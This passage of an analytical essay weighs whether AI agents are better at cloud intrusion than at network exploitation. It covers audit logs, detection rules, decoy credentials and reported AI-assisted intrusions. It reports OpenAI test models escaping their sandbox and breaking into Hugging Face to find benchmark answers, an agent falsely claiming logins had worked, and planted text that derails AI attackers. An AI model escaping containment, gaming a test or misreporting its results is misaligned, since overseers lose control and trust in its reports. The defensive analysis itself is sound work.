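The scores also reward completeness, which matters more to a defender than to an intruder. With full help, Opus 4.8 scored 0.94 for reaching the right yes-or-no conclusion but 0.78 for the full answer. A defender needs to find every former employee who still has access, while an intruder may need only one. But the agent started with records from all eight systems, which an intruder would first have to obtain. Only three of the 50 questions required linking records through three or more steps, so the test provides little evidence about long routes.

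### Sign-in controls

Some identity controls require a device that an agent may not have, however well it reasons. An identity provider may ask for a second factor, such as a phone or security key, and may admit only computers that the company manages. Sign-in pages are also designed for people, so an agent may be unable to operate them. Better models help only with operating the pages.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) found that operating web pages was a serious weakness for agents at the time. With a university's permission, ten professionals and several agents attacked its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its better configuration outscored nine of the ten professionals, but ARTEMIS couldn't use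 a browser's graphical interface.

Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw in a web page for controlling a Windows machine remotely. ARTEMIS searched online for known flaws in the product, reported minor misconfigurations and moved on. It found the serious flaw only in some later trials, after the researchers pointed it towards the machine.

ARTEMIS also claimed to have logged in with default passwords when the logins had failed. The server had returned HTTP status 200, which means success, but only because it had loaded the login page again. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. Cloud APIs are less likely to cause this mistake because they usually return an explicit error when they deny a request.

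Working from the command line was sometimes an advantage. One old server had encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, and none of the professionals managed to exploit it as a result. Both configurations of ARTEMIS did, without using a browser.

Agents have since become much better at using graphical interfaces. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and 78.7% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, above the reported human baseline. Coding agents could also do many of the tasks from the command line, without the graphical interface. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% through the graphical interface, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

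Long tasks are still harder for agents. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that even leading models complete few of them in full. Signing in takes much less time, so having to use web pages probably doesn't by itself stop the best current agents.

Sign-in checks that require the employee's phone are a more durable obstacle. An intruder can get around them by persuading the employee to cooperate, as the callers in the ShinyHunters thefts did, or by stealing a session token after the employee has signed in. A leaked access key may not trigger a second-factor check. Where persuasion is needed, a person could make the call and then hand the open session to an agent, which would still do most of the work inside the account.

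These controls give network exploitation an advantage for an agent working entirely alone, because exploiting a flawed server may not require an employee's phone or an approved laptop. If a company protects its sign-ins well, leaks no keys and is slow to patch its servers, the exploit may be the easier way in, even though the later steps of the attack would be easier in the cloud.

### Trying a request instead of predicting it

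The studies of policy reasoning test whether models can predict how a provider will respond to a request. An intruder with a valid credential can often just send the request, and the provider will apply every policy layer correctly, including those the intruder can't read.

Suppose an intruder wants to make 100 different requests and the credential permits five of them. Trying all 100 finds all five but produces 95 refusals. Now suppose a model first predicts which requests will succeed, and is right 68% of the time for permitted and forbidden requests alike. On average, it will select 3.4 of the five permitted requests and about 30 of the forbidden ones. Trying only those cuts refusals by two-thirds but misses about a third of the useful permissions. An agent that predicts poorly can therefore still find useful permissions, but it has to choose between missing some of them and causing more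 refusals, which can appear in the audit log.

Trial and error works best for requests that only list or read data. Some permissions can't be tested without consequences. For example, a successful request to delete a file deletes it. An intruder also can't test what a distant role permits until they have taken on the roles that lead to it, and sign-in systems may lock an account after a few wrong attempts. Prediction is most useful in these cases, so a model's weakness at it hurts the intruder most.

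An intruder also doesn't need to understand the whole account, because one mistake that leads to something valuable is enough. If an agent has a 30% chance of finding each such mistake, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one rises from 30% in an account with one mistake to about 83% (1 − 0.7^5) in an account with five. An agent's weakness at reading policies should therefore matter least in badly run accounts.

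Some mistakes require no policy analysis. Mostofa and colleagues describe how Microsoft researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data in 2023 by sharing a download link meant for a single dataset. The link's token gave full control over an internal storage account.

People are bad at reading policies too. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, then uses a language model to shorten the result. The tool discards the short version if it differs too much from the exact one. In a user study, participants reviewed changes to policies. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time when reading the raw policy text and 93% of the time with the tool.

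The 39% suggests that human intruders have much the same difficulty reading policies, but it comes from a different task from the models' 59.1–67.9%, so it doesn't show that models read them better than people. The human difficulty matters for whether agents can replace human intruders, but it doesn't show whether agents are better at cloud intrusion than at network exploitation. For that comparison, it matters more that owners who can't tell what their own policies allow will leave more mistakes for an agent to find.

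## The case that cloud logs expose agents

The other main objection to the cloud argument is that the provider's logs expose agents. An agent that discovers its permissions by trying them leaves a series of refused requests in those logs. Even if it navigates the account well, a defender might notice it and cut off its access before it reaches the data.

### What a cloud audit log contains

An audit log, which AWS calls CloudTrail, is the cloud provider's record of API requests. An entry shows which identity made the request, what it asked for, whether the provider allowed it, the time, the caller's network address and the software that sent the request. In the cryptocurrency scenario that AWS uses for training, a single entry shows an investigator that the session had no second authentication factor and that the intruder already knew which of the company's internal networks to use.

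By default, CloudTrail records control-plane activity but leaves out most data-plane activity. Creating a storage area produces an entry, but reading a file in it doesn't unless the customer has turned on that kind of logging, which costs extra. CloudTrail may therefore have no record of the theft. In AWS's scenario about deleted files, it has no entries from the intruder's session in the 14 minutes before the first deletion. The storage service's separate access log, which customers also have to turn on, shows the intruder copying a customer database three minutes after the session's first request.

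CloudTrail doesn't cover what programs do inside a rented server either. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes intruders who reached companies' production secrets even though AWS refused some of their requests, and warns that gaps in CloudTrail affect detection.

AWS also takes about five minutes on average to deliver log entries after a request, and it doesn't guarantee that time. The customer's monitoring software then has to collect and check the entries.

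On a company's own server, the operating system and other programs usually write their logs to that machine's disk, where an intruder who takes full control of the machine can alter or delete them. Careful companies copy the logs elsewhere and install monitoring software, but they have to do this for every machine, and a server they miss may have no useful record. Where the monitoring software is running, though, it can record each program that starts and block one within seconds. It provides more detail than CloudTrail, with less delay.

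An intruder can hardly avoid being recorded in cloud logs. Every control-plane request must pass the provider's checks, and the provider logs it on its own systems, where the customer's credentials can't be used to change the entry. An intruder with strong enough permissions may be able to stop the customer's long-term copies of the log, but that takes another request, which the provider also records. AWS keeps 90 days of control-plane history that customers can't switch off or delete. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends storing the long-term copies outside the environment they describe, so that one stolen identity can't reach both.

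### How a detection rule works

Because nobody reads every log entry, security teams use detection rules, which search the logs automatically and raise an alert when entries match a pattern. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, publishes many of its rules. One of them, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, raises an alert when one identity makes more than five distinct discovery calls within ten seconds. A discovery call lists or describes something without changing it.

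The rule counts different kinds of request, so it matches a program that requests information about users, roles, storage, databases, servers and encryption keys in quick succession, but not one that requests the same list a hundred times. Someone holding an unfamiliar access key needs that information, and an agent can request it much faster than a person can.

A company's own software can also trigger Elastic's rule for bursts of discovery calls. Inventory tools, deployment systems and security scanners all make such bursts, so Elastic rates the rule as low severity, with a risk score of 21 out of 100. An analyst who receives the alert has to find out whether the identity belongs to known automation and whether the network address is familiar. Elastic also advises checking what the identity did in the 30 minutes before and after, such as taking on a role, creating a key or reading data.

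The rule runs every five minutes, which adds two and a half minutes to the wait on average. With CloudTrail's usual delivery time included, the alert arrives seven or eight minutes after the calls, and someone still has to look at it.

### The CyberStrikeAI record

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* (November 2026) describes an intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI, an AI attack tool. The evidence comes from CloudTrail logs. The intruder used eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days, and at one point made 56 API calls in 141 milliseconds. Microsoft has linked the same tool to a break-in at an internet provider, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

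That burst works out at one call every 2.5 milliseconds, too fast for a person to type or for a language model to read each reply and choose the next request. Ordinary code almost certainly sent the calls as a batch, whether a person or a model decided on them. The speed therefore showed automation, but that is weak evidence of an attack because the company's own tools are automated too. It becomes suspicious when it comes from an identity that has never behaved that way before. Elastic built two new detections for the case.

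The intruder kept some kind of access for 16 days even though it was conspicuous within a fraction of a second, which counts against the case that cloud logs expose agents. The 16 days don't show when the defenders first noticed, and the intruder may have been inactive for much of that time. But logs detailed enough to reconstruct an intrusion afterwards evidently don't guarantee that anyone ends it quickly. Because eight identities were involved, disabling the first suspicious one might have changed little.

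### How likely a noisy agent is to provoke a response

Suppose each denied call has a 2% chance of prompting somebody to respond, independently of the others. The chance that 50 denied calls prompt at least one response is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

The 2% figure is only illustrative, but it shows how poor policy reasoning can raise the risk of a response. In the earlier example, an intruder tried 100 requests and received 95 refusals. If each refusal had a 2% chance of bringing a response, the intruder would face an 85% chance of one overall. An intruder whose model picked out the promising requests first would receive about 30 refusals and face a 45% chance.

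The weak assumption is again that each refusal has an independent chance of drawing a response. If half of all companies never look at refusals and the other half have a 4% chance of responding to each one, the average is still 2%, but 50 refusals lead to a response only about 44% of the time. At the companies that never look, an agent can trigger any number of refusals without drawing a response.

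Companies have a reason not to look at every refusal, which is that nearly all of them are innocent. The chance that an alert is real depends on how rare intruders are. Let p be the share of sessions that belong to intruders, d the share of those that a rule flags, and f the share of legitimate sessions that it flags by mistake. Then:

P(intruder, given an alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Say one session in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and a rule flags 90% of intruder sessions and 1% of legitimate ones. In a million sessions, the rule flags 90 of the 100 intruder sessions and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 0.9% of alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, an analyst spends nearly 19 hours for every intruder session found.

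Because of false alarms, a rule that sounds accurate can carry a low severity rating, and an agent's noise may not matter. A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but also misses more intruders.

### Blending in and finishing first

Valid credentials make it harder to tell an intruder's activity from legitimate work. In AWS's deletion scenario, the intruder had labelled the session to look like a developer's migration script. The investigators discovered this by checking the label against the company's deployment history and the caller's network address. But they began investigating because of an alert about deleted files, and by then the intruder had already copied the data.

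Even good alerts may need somebody to connect them. In another AWS scenario, one intrusion triggers separate alerts about failed permission requests, sign-ins without a second factor and unusual calls to an AI service in a different region.

Real attacks by agents do seem to be noisy. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud-security company Wiz, describe them that way in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) and offer ways to detect them. But agents are noisy outside the cloud too. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* summarises what Google's incident responders saw from ARTEX, a framework that gives a team of AI agents a goal and lets them work out how to reach it. One agent generated 240 log events while trying to take control of a server through its database. Another listed more than 110,000 entries from a company's internal directory, and a third used an application's notification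 feature to email over 1,300 employees.

So the objection doesn't give network exploitation a clear lead. Rehearsing an exploit in private leaves no trace for the victim to find, but an agent inside a network may be just as conspicuous as one in a cloud account. The cloud adds a single record of every control-plane request. But Tracebit notes that "loud is different from caught", and the record helps only a company that watches it.

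Responders may also have too little time to act on an alert. Researchers at Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders, let ten AI models attack a test AWS environment in 951 runs. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that the agents gained administrator permissions in 14 minutes on average. If an alert appears after seven or eight minutes, a responder has about six minutes to read it, decide that it is real and act, and less time if the model is faster than average.

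### Decoy credentials

Defenders can reduce false alarms by planting decoy credentials, which no legitimate user has a reason to touch. A decoy looks like a real key and sits where an intruder would search, but gives access to nothing of value. Any attempt to use it raises an alert that identifies the key, and the defender knows where that key was planted.

Decoys can expose an intruder without defenders having to recognise it as an AI. The security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr put fake AWS credentials on a small group of decoy machines and describes the results in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026). Over six days, one operator stole 53 of the credentials using what looked like a single script. The thief tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it, and the use of a planted key set off an alert.

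AWS runs a decoy network called MadPot. One decoy posed as a server offering tools to AI models, including a tool that appeared to fetch cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a visitor picked out that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and had tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. The visitor then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and tried five ways of moving data out. AWS has only moderate confidence that the visitor was an AI agent. A fixed script wouldn't normally be able to use unfamiliar tools, but a carefully written one could have been as fast.

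The earlier base-rate example shows the value of a decoy. Its second column assumes that a decoy catches as many intruders as the ordinary rule, but only one legitimate session in 100,000 touches it.

| In a million sessions, 100 of them intruders' | Ordinary rule | Decoy credential |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate sessions flagged | 9,999 | 10 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 0.9% | 90% |

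Most of the evidence on how often agents touch decoys comes from Tracebit. In the 951-run study, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action, which is earlier than the discovery rule would usually trigger. But a responder who takes 20 minutes would still be too late in most of those runs.

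Tracebit then tested AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, with six models. This time the researchers planted nine traps designed not only to raise alerts but also to waste an agent's time or mislead it. One was a fake security report that described genuinely vulnerable resources as decoys.

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
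| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

Agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs. They reached an objective in 11 of them, compared with 58 of 60 when there were no traps or decoys. The drop came from the traps, since no defender stepped in and each run continued until the agent succeeded, gave up or ran out of time.

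An earlier version of the idea hid one piece of text in a decoy secret, written to derail any AI that read it. SecurityBrief UK reports that the text cut the share of runs in which agents became administrators from 57% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 became an administrator in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

These effects are large, but the company that sells the product measured them. Tracebit (2026) notes that the results for the nine traps come from one AWS environment, with about ten runs per model and scenario. Because the environment was a replica, the results provide little evidence about how often real employees would touch a decoy by accident. A scanner that reads every stored secret would also read the fake ones.

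Attackers can also adapt. Tracebit acknowledges that AI can search large amounts of data for decoys that don't fit their surroundings, and its own test agents sometimes identified the AWS environment as fake. But according to Brucato, just warning a model that there might be decoys sharply reduced how often it compromised the whole environment. An agent that avoids everything that could be a trap will also avoid some real targets.

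### Containment without waiting for a person

If a warning comes only minutes before the damage, software may have to act on it. For unexpected bursts of discovery calls, Elastic advises disabling or replacing the access key and restricting the network connections of the machine that sent them. A program could disable a key within seconds of an alert.

Whether a company should allow automatic containment depends on the same base rates. With the ordinary rule in the example, it would cut off 111 legitimate sessions for every intruder. Some of those sessions would belong to systems that run the company's products, so containment could cause more outages than the attackers do. With the decoy, it would cut off one legitimate session for every nine intruders, which many companies would accept.

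Disabling one key quickly may also fail to end an intrusion. The CyberStrikeAI intruder had eight identities, so disabling the one that raised the alert would have left up to seven unless the defenders identified the others in time.

### AI investigators

Defenders might use their own agents to work that out. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said in December 2026 that threats can become problems within seconds. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) describes how AWS is assessing whether it can trust AI agents with critical security tasks.

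AI systems can already answer questions about a cloud environment quickly. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave three systems the same 28 questions about a live AWS environment with several accounts, such as which identities would give an intruder the widest reach. Two were general coding agents, Claude Code running on Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, which could query the environment through a read-only command line. The third was a product from Sola Security that maps the environment in advance. Each system averaged between two and a half and three and a quarter minutes per question, which would fit inside an eight-minute warning.

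Completeness was the problem. The researchers pooled the findings from all three systems, weighted them by how much they mattered for security, and scored each system by its share:

coverage = weight of the system's validated findings ÷ weight of all findings in the pool

Sola's product scored 0.549, Claude Code 0.340 and Codex 0.281. The researchers all work for Sola Security. Their pool can't include anything that all three systems missed, so even Sola's true coverage may be lower than its score. Sola's product also had a prepared map, while the other two agents started with nothing. Defenders can make such a map before an attack, but intruders usually can't.

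The coding agents' most worrying mistake was generalizing from a small sample, which is a concern regardless of who won the comparison. Asked which roles could read the company's stored files, Claude Code stated that none of the storage areas had its own access policy, but it had sampled only 40 of roughly 5,000. In fact, 65 had policies granting read access to any principal, although other settings might still have blocked some of that access. Claude Code disclosed its sample size, but in a separate field below the answer. The researchers saw this pattern in both coding agents but didn't measure how often it occurred.

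Their questions were about what an intruder could reach, but an incident responder has to establish what the intruder did. The closest evidence on how well agents do this comes from other benchmarks that Goldberg and colleagues cite. In one, agents answered investigation questions using 57 tables of logs from a test Azure environment, and the best agent scored 0.606. In another, agents had to reconstruct attacks, and the best recovered 39.6% of the steps.

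If an investigator examines only a fraction of an account and reports that no other identity is affected, the intruder may still have a working key.

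## What recorded AI-assisted cloud intrusions show

On 28 November 2025, an intruder found AWS keys that a company had left in public storage, and about eight minutes later had administrator rights in the company's account. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstruct the attack from CloudTrail logs and conclude that the intruder used language models throughout. Sysdig, which published their report, sells cloud-security software.

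A few cases of AI-assisted cloud intrusion are now public. They involved real victims' policies, monitoring and mistakes, but investigators usually had to infer from traces how much of the work an AI did.

### From a public key to an administrator's rights

The public storage held reference data for AI models. Its name followed conventions common among AI tools, and the intruder had been searching for such names. The keys belonged to a user that the company had probably created to automate some of its AI work. That user could read most of the account and change parts of it, so the intruder didn't need a software flaw to get in or go further.

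After about six minutes of listing resources, the intruder began trying to take on roles. Attempts on roles called "admin" and "Administrator" failed, but attempts on three others succeeded. (Brucato and Clark's narrative lists two of those three as failures, while their table and timeline list them as successes.) None of the three seems to have given enough access, because the intruder then used an over-broad permission elsewhere to gain more. The first attempt to do so targeted a user whose name began with "admin" but who wasn't an administrator. After several attempts, the intruder succeeded with a user who was an administrator, though the name didn't show it. Three minutes later, the intruder created a new administrator account.

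In Unit 42's staged test, an agent found the valuable dataset by its label. In this intrusion, a label was misleading, but the mistake mattered little because the failed attempt didn't lock the intruder out. A cloud intrusion should go this way if retrying is easy. The person or model choosing the targets didn't need to be good at predicting permissions.

Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the attack. Fourteen were temporary sessions, which used only six roles. The other five were user accounts, four that already existed and one that the intruder created. The attack therefore involved eleven separate identities, and a defender would have had to disable all eleven to remove the intruder.

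Attempts to move into other accounts went badly. The victim's account belonged to a larger organisation, and the intruder tried a default administrator role in one account after another, including the organisation's management account, where AWS doesn't create that role. Three of the account numbers the intruder tried didn't belong to the organisation. Two were runs of digits, one ascending and one descending, and the third may belong to an unrelated customer. Brucato and Clark read these as possible hallucinations, plausible details invented by a language model. But the ascending run is also a placeholder in AWS's documentation, so a person could have copied it from an example and left it in.

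With an administrator's rights, the intruder copied stored secrets, logs, source code and internal files, and read the findings of AWS's own tool for spotting resources and identities with too much access. Customers use those findings to fix mistakes, but an intruder who reads them can skip some of the policy analysis that language models find hard.

The intruder called AI models through the company's account 13 times and tried to rent a very large server for AI work. Five attempts failed because AWS had no capacity. The intruder did start a smaller server, at $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes for reasons Brucato and Clark could not establish. The intruder lost access one hour and 51 minutes after taking the keys.

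The best evidence that the intruder used AI is in the code. One script tried to download training software from a nonexistent GitHub page under Anthropic's name, the kind of detail models often invent. Another had comments in Serbian and unusually complete error handling, and the intruder produced it very fast. One session was named "claude-session", although anyone can type that. A model probably wrote the scripts, but the evidence that a model also chose the steps is weaker, since a person could have read the listings and asked a chatbot for each script in turn. The timeline also has no recorded activity between the eleventh minute and the fifty-eighth, which would be an odd pause for an agent working alone.

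### Intrusions that began with a weak application

Sysdig calls an intrusion of 10 May 2026 the first agent-driven one it has captured, so it presumably doesn't count the November case as agent-driven. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the May intrusion began with a published flaw in Marimo, a browser-based notebook for writing and running code. A single request to an unpatched copy gave the intruder a command line on the machine running it. This was network exploitation, but it needed none of the byte-level work of a memory-corruption exploit.

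The intruder searched the machine and found two cloud credentials. About an hour later, the intruder used one of them to list the secrets stored in AWS, picked out a login key for another server and retrieved it, all within about 20 seconds. That server gave access to an internal database, which the intruder copied in less than two minutes through eight parallel sessions. The timestamps for the whole chain span almost 69 minutes, although Clark's summary gives the total as under an hour. Most of that time was spent waiting, with just under six minutes between the first use of the cloud credential and the last database query.

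Clark gives several signs that an agent was composing the attack as it went. One block of commands opened with a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". The commands produced short, neatly separated output, which suits a model that can read only a limited amount of text at once. A database password from one reply appeared in a later step.

Clark also argues that the intruder guessed which tables to query, because nothing on the server identified the application that owned the database, and one of the tables doesn't exist in the application that the others resemble. This is less convincing, because the intruder had requested a list of tables eight seconds earlier and the odd name may have been on it. Still, eight seconds is quick for a person to read a list and write the next query.

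Nearly all these signs come from the attack on an ordinary server and its database. The intruder got the key to that server from the cloud, through an inventory it could request and read, as the cloud argument predicts. But the agent evidently had little trouble at a command line either. Clark argues that agents change how much effort an attack takes rather than what attackers can do. A scripted attacker has to build a playbook for each new kind of target, while an agent can work one out during the attack. This reduces the effort of attacking networks as much as clouds.

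In July 2026 Sygnia, an Israeli security company, reported on a lone attacker who spent about 72 hours in an AWS environment to extort the victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports that the attacker obtained an access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application and needed no previously unknown flaw. AI-assisted workflows then simultaneously searched for secrets, created ways to get back in, copied databases, and disrupted services to show the victim what could happen. The article mentions no failed steps and attributes part of the attacker's success to gaps in the victim's monitoring and identity controls. The extortion worked, according to OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours*.

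The evidence for AI in Sygnia's case is weaker. *The 72-Hour Breach* (Callahan, 2026) reports that four keys from four accounts made requests from the same network address within one second. Like the CyberStrikeAI burst, this shows that software sent the requests, but not what directed the software. The attacker also used scripts adapted to the victim's environment, which suggests a language model more strongly than the timing does. But Sygnia didn't identify a specific model, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* notes, and a person may have made the important decisions.

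Investigators had more evidence in a ransomware case that lasted less than ten hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* says that the attacker told investigators about the AI agents during negotiations. Extortionists have reasons to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found files that agents used to share information and parallel calls to several AI models. The attacker broke in through a public API. Agents then collected passwords and tokens from the company's code, used them to take over the system that stored the company's secrets, and obtained keys to its cloud AI services. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions.

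During that attack, the attacker tried to plant back doors in the files that define the company's cloud set-up, but a rule restricting changes to those files blocked the attempt. This kind of control can work even if nobody notices the agent and the agent reasons well.

### Collecting credentials in bulk

Agents can also gather credentials from many places without going deep into any one account. "From Prompting to Autonomy", the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes such a campaign. In the second quarter of 2026, an actor who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built an agent system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the system compromised thousands of credentials in under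 six hours, troubleshooting and changing network addresses without an operator.

According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, the six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign. The break-in came before those six hours, so the figure doesn't measure how hard it was to get in. People had also done some of the thinking beforehand, since the scanning and harvesting followed prepared playbooks. Still, a prompt and playbooks are firmer evidence of AI use than speed alone.

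Harvesting credentials differs from the November intrusion because an agent can fail against most of its targets and still collect thousands. It may never have to work out what one company's policies permit, so the campaign provides little evidence about the hardest stage of a cloud intrusion.

Some reports about AI and cloud theft don't involve an AI attacker. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* mentions an intruder in Google's report who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud. That intruder wanted to use AI at the victim's expense, but may not have used it to carry out the theft. The November intruder seems to have used AI both for the theft and at the victim's expense.

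Attackers can now use ready-made agent systems. ARTEX has been openly available since July 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Test d’intrusion : ces frameworks agentiques détournés à des fins malveillantes* (2026). Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that such frameworks can chain reconnaissance, vulnerability testing and later steps, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. LeMagIT's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026) reports that attacks involving them appeared in Asia in September and have kept spreading.

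On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on what it calls machine-speed intrusions. None of the noisy ARTEX agents described earlier worked on a cloud control plane.

A month later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) reports that the agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI among five frameworks. CISA assessed that these frameworks use the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster, against more victims and along more paths at once. The alert gives no details of individual incidents, so it can't be used to count how many involved clouds. It recommends defences against both network exploitation (fewer exposed machines and better-prioritised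 patching) and identity attacks (stronger sign-in and narrower permissions).

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In one case, the company running the AI agents confirmed that they carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, and went looking for the answers. They were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in a service that supplied their test machines with software packages.

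Credentials mattered at almost every stage after that. OpenAI's later technical report says that on 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them where other agents could use them. On 11 July an agent published a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose some of their own files while processing it. The exposed files included credentials for the company's production systems. Agents then found another flaw that let them run their own code on the servers, and eventually did so on 41 of them.

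Starting from the first of these servers, the agents gained administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A cluster is a group of machines that runs a company's services and is managed through one API. Like a cloud's control plane, that API checks each request against the caller's permissions. An agent used one stolen token to read the secret for Hugging Face's cluster-access tool, then used the tool to list about 54 destinations.

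Agents also took credentials for several public clouds, the company's code, its internal messaging and its VPN, the private connection that staff use to reach internal systems. They used the VPN credentials to get around network restrictions protecting the company's code, and downloaded four private repositories. Elsewhere, agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They sent traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two.

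Permissions did stop some agents. An agent running on GPT-5.6 reproduced the code-execution exploit on another Hugging Face server and obtained that machine's temporary credentials. These let it read information about that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. For this agent, the exploit worked and the access rules limited what it could do, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the cloud argument.

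Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out five days before OpenAI's statement, when Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had broken in. It starts with the malicious dataset and doesn't mention the exposed user credentials, perhaps because those accounts had looked like ordinary users. Otherwise, the two companies describe much the same sequence, in which the agents ran code on a server, took control of the machine beneath it, stole cloud and cluster credentials, and moved between clusters over a weekend.

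Hugging Face concluded from more than 17,000 events it had recorded that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from end to end, although it couldn't identify the model. OpenAI's investigation confirmed that agents were responsible, so investigators can correctly identify an agent-run attack from the victim's records alone. This doesn't show that they can do so when the records are much sparser, as in Sygnia's case.

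Monitoring also detected the activity, though late. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion by combining several signals. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved after an alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related API calls. Those calls came from a separate test run, six days after the last reported activity at Hugging Face.

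The agents' task was to write exploits, and they collected keys instead, but they also exploited software flaws to get online and to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The incident therefore doesn't clearly show agents choosing credentials over exploits. Exploiting flaws evidently wasn't very hard for the strongest of these agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. That fits the trend in exploit scores. The argument that cloud attacks suit agents better relies on models being weak at exploitation, and the best models are becoming less so.

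### How fast, and compared with what

The cases show that an attacker using AI can start with a leaked key or a weak application and go on to gain administrator rights, steal databases or successfully extort a victim. This can happen quickly, although the reported times measure different things.

| Intrusion | Reported time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, November 2025 | 8 minutes | Theft of the keys | An administrator's rights |
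| Marimo, May 2026 | 69 minutes | First connection to the notebook | Copying of the database |
| Google's harvesting case | Under 6 hours | Planning, after the break-in | Harvest of credentials |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | Under 10 hours | Breach of a public API | Misuse of the company's AI services |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Under 13 hours | Code running on one server | Control across several clusters |
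| Sygnia's extortion case | About 72 hours | Start of the intrusion | End of the intrusion |

The shortest intrusion left defenders almost no time to respond, since an alert from Elastic's discovery rule would have arrived at about the time the November intruder became an administrator. The table can't be used to rank the attackers, because the order depends on when timing starts. Timed from the first use of the cloud key, the Marimo intrusion would have taken six minutes and been the shortest.

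AI's contribution to the speed is harder to determine. Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally have needed around two weeks for the ransomware attack. The agents were at least 33 times as fast if that means two weeks around the clock (336 hours), or about eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Both figures depend on Unit 42's estimate because nobody ran the same attack without AI. Prepared scripts can also be just as fast without a model.

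A fairer comparison would be with a skilled person who has good scripts but has never seen the account before. A model could help most by speeding up the adaptation of those scripts to the account, which is also the part of the November and Marimo intrusions that best fits AI use. None of the reports measures how long that adaptation would have taken a person.

### What incident reports leave out

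Whether agents do better in clouds than on networks is a question about success rates, and a collection of incidents can't provide those. The number of published cases depends on three things:

published cases = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone detects, investigates and publishes

Suppose attackers use agents 1,000 times against clouds and 1,000 times against conventional networks, and succeed 10% of the time in both, which makes 100 intrusions of each kind. If 10% of the cloud intrusions become public but only 2% of the network intrusions do, readers see ten cloud cases and two network cases. Agents would look five times as good at cloud intrusion even though their success rates were the same.

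The share of intrusions that becomes public could well differ between cloud and network attacks. CloudTrail logs are harder to destroy than a machine's own logs, so investigators may find cloud cases easier to reconstruct. But an intruder who uses valid credentials and copies data quietly may never be noticed. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The number of attempts may differ too, since attackers go where the valuable data is.

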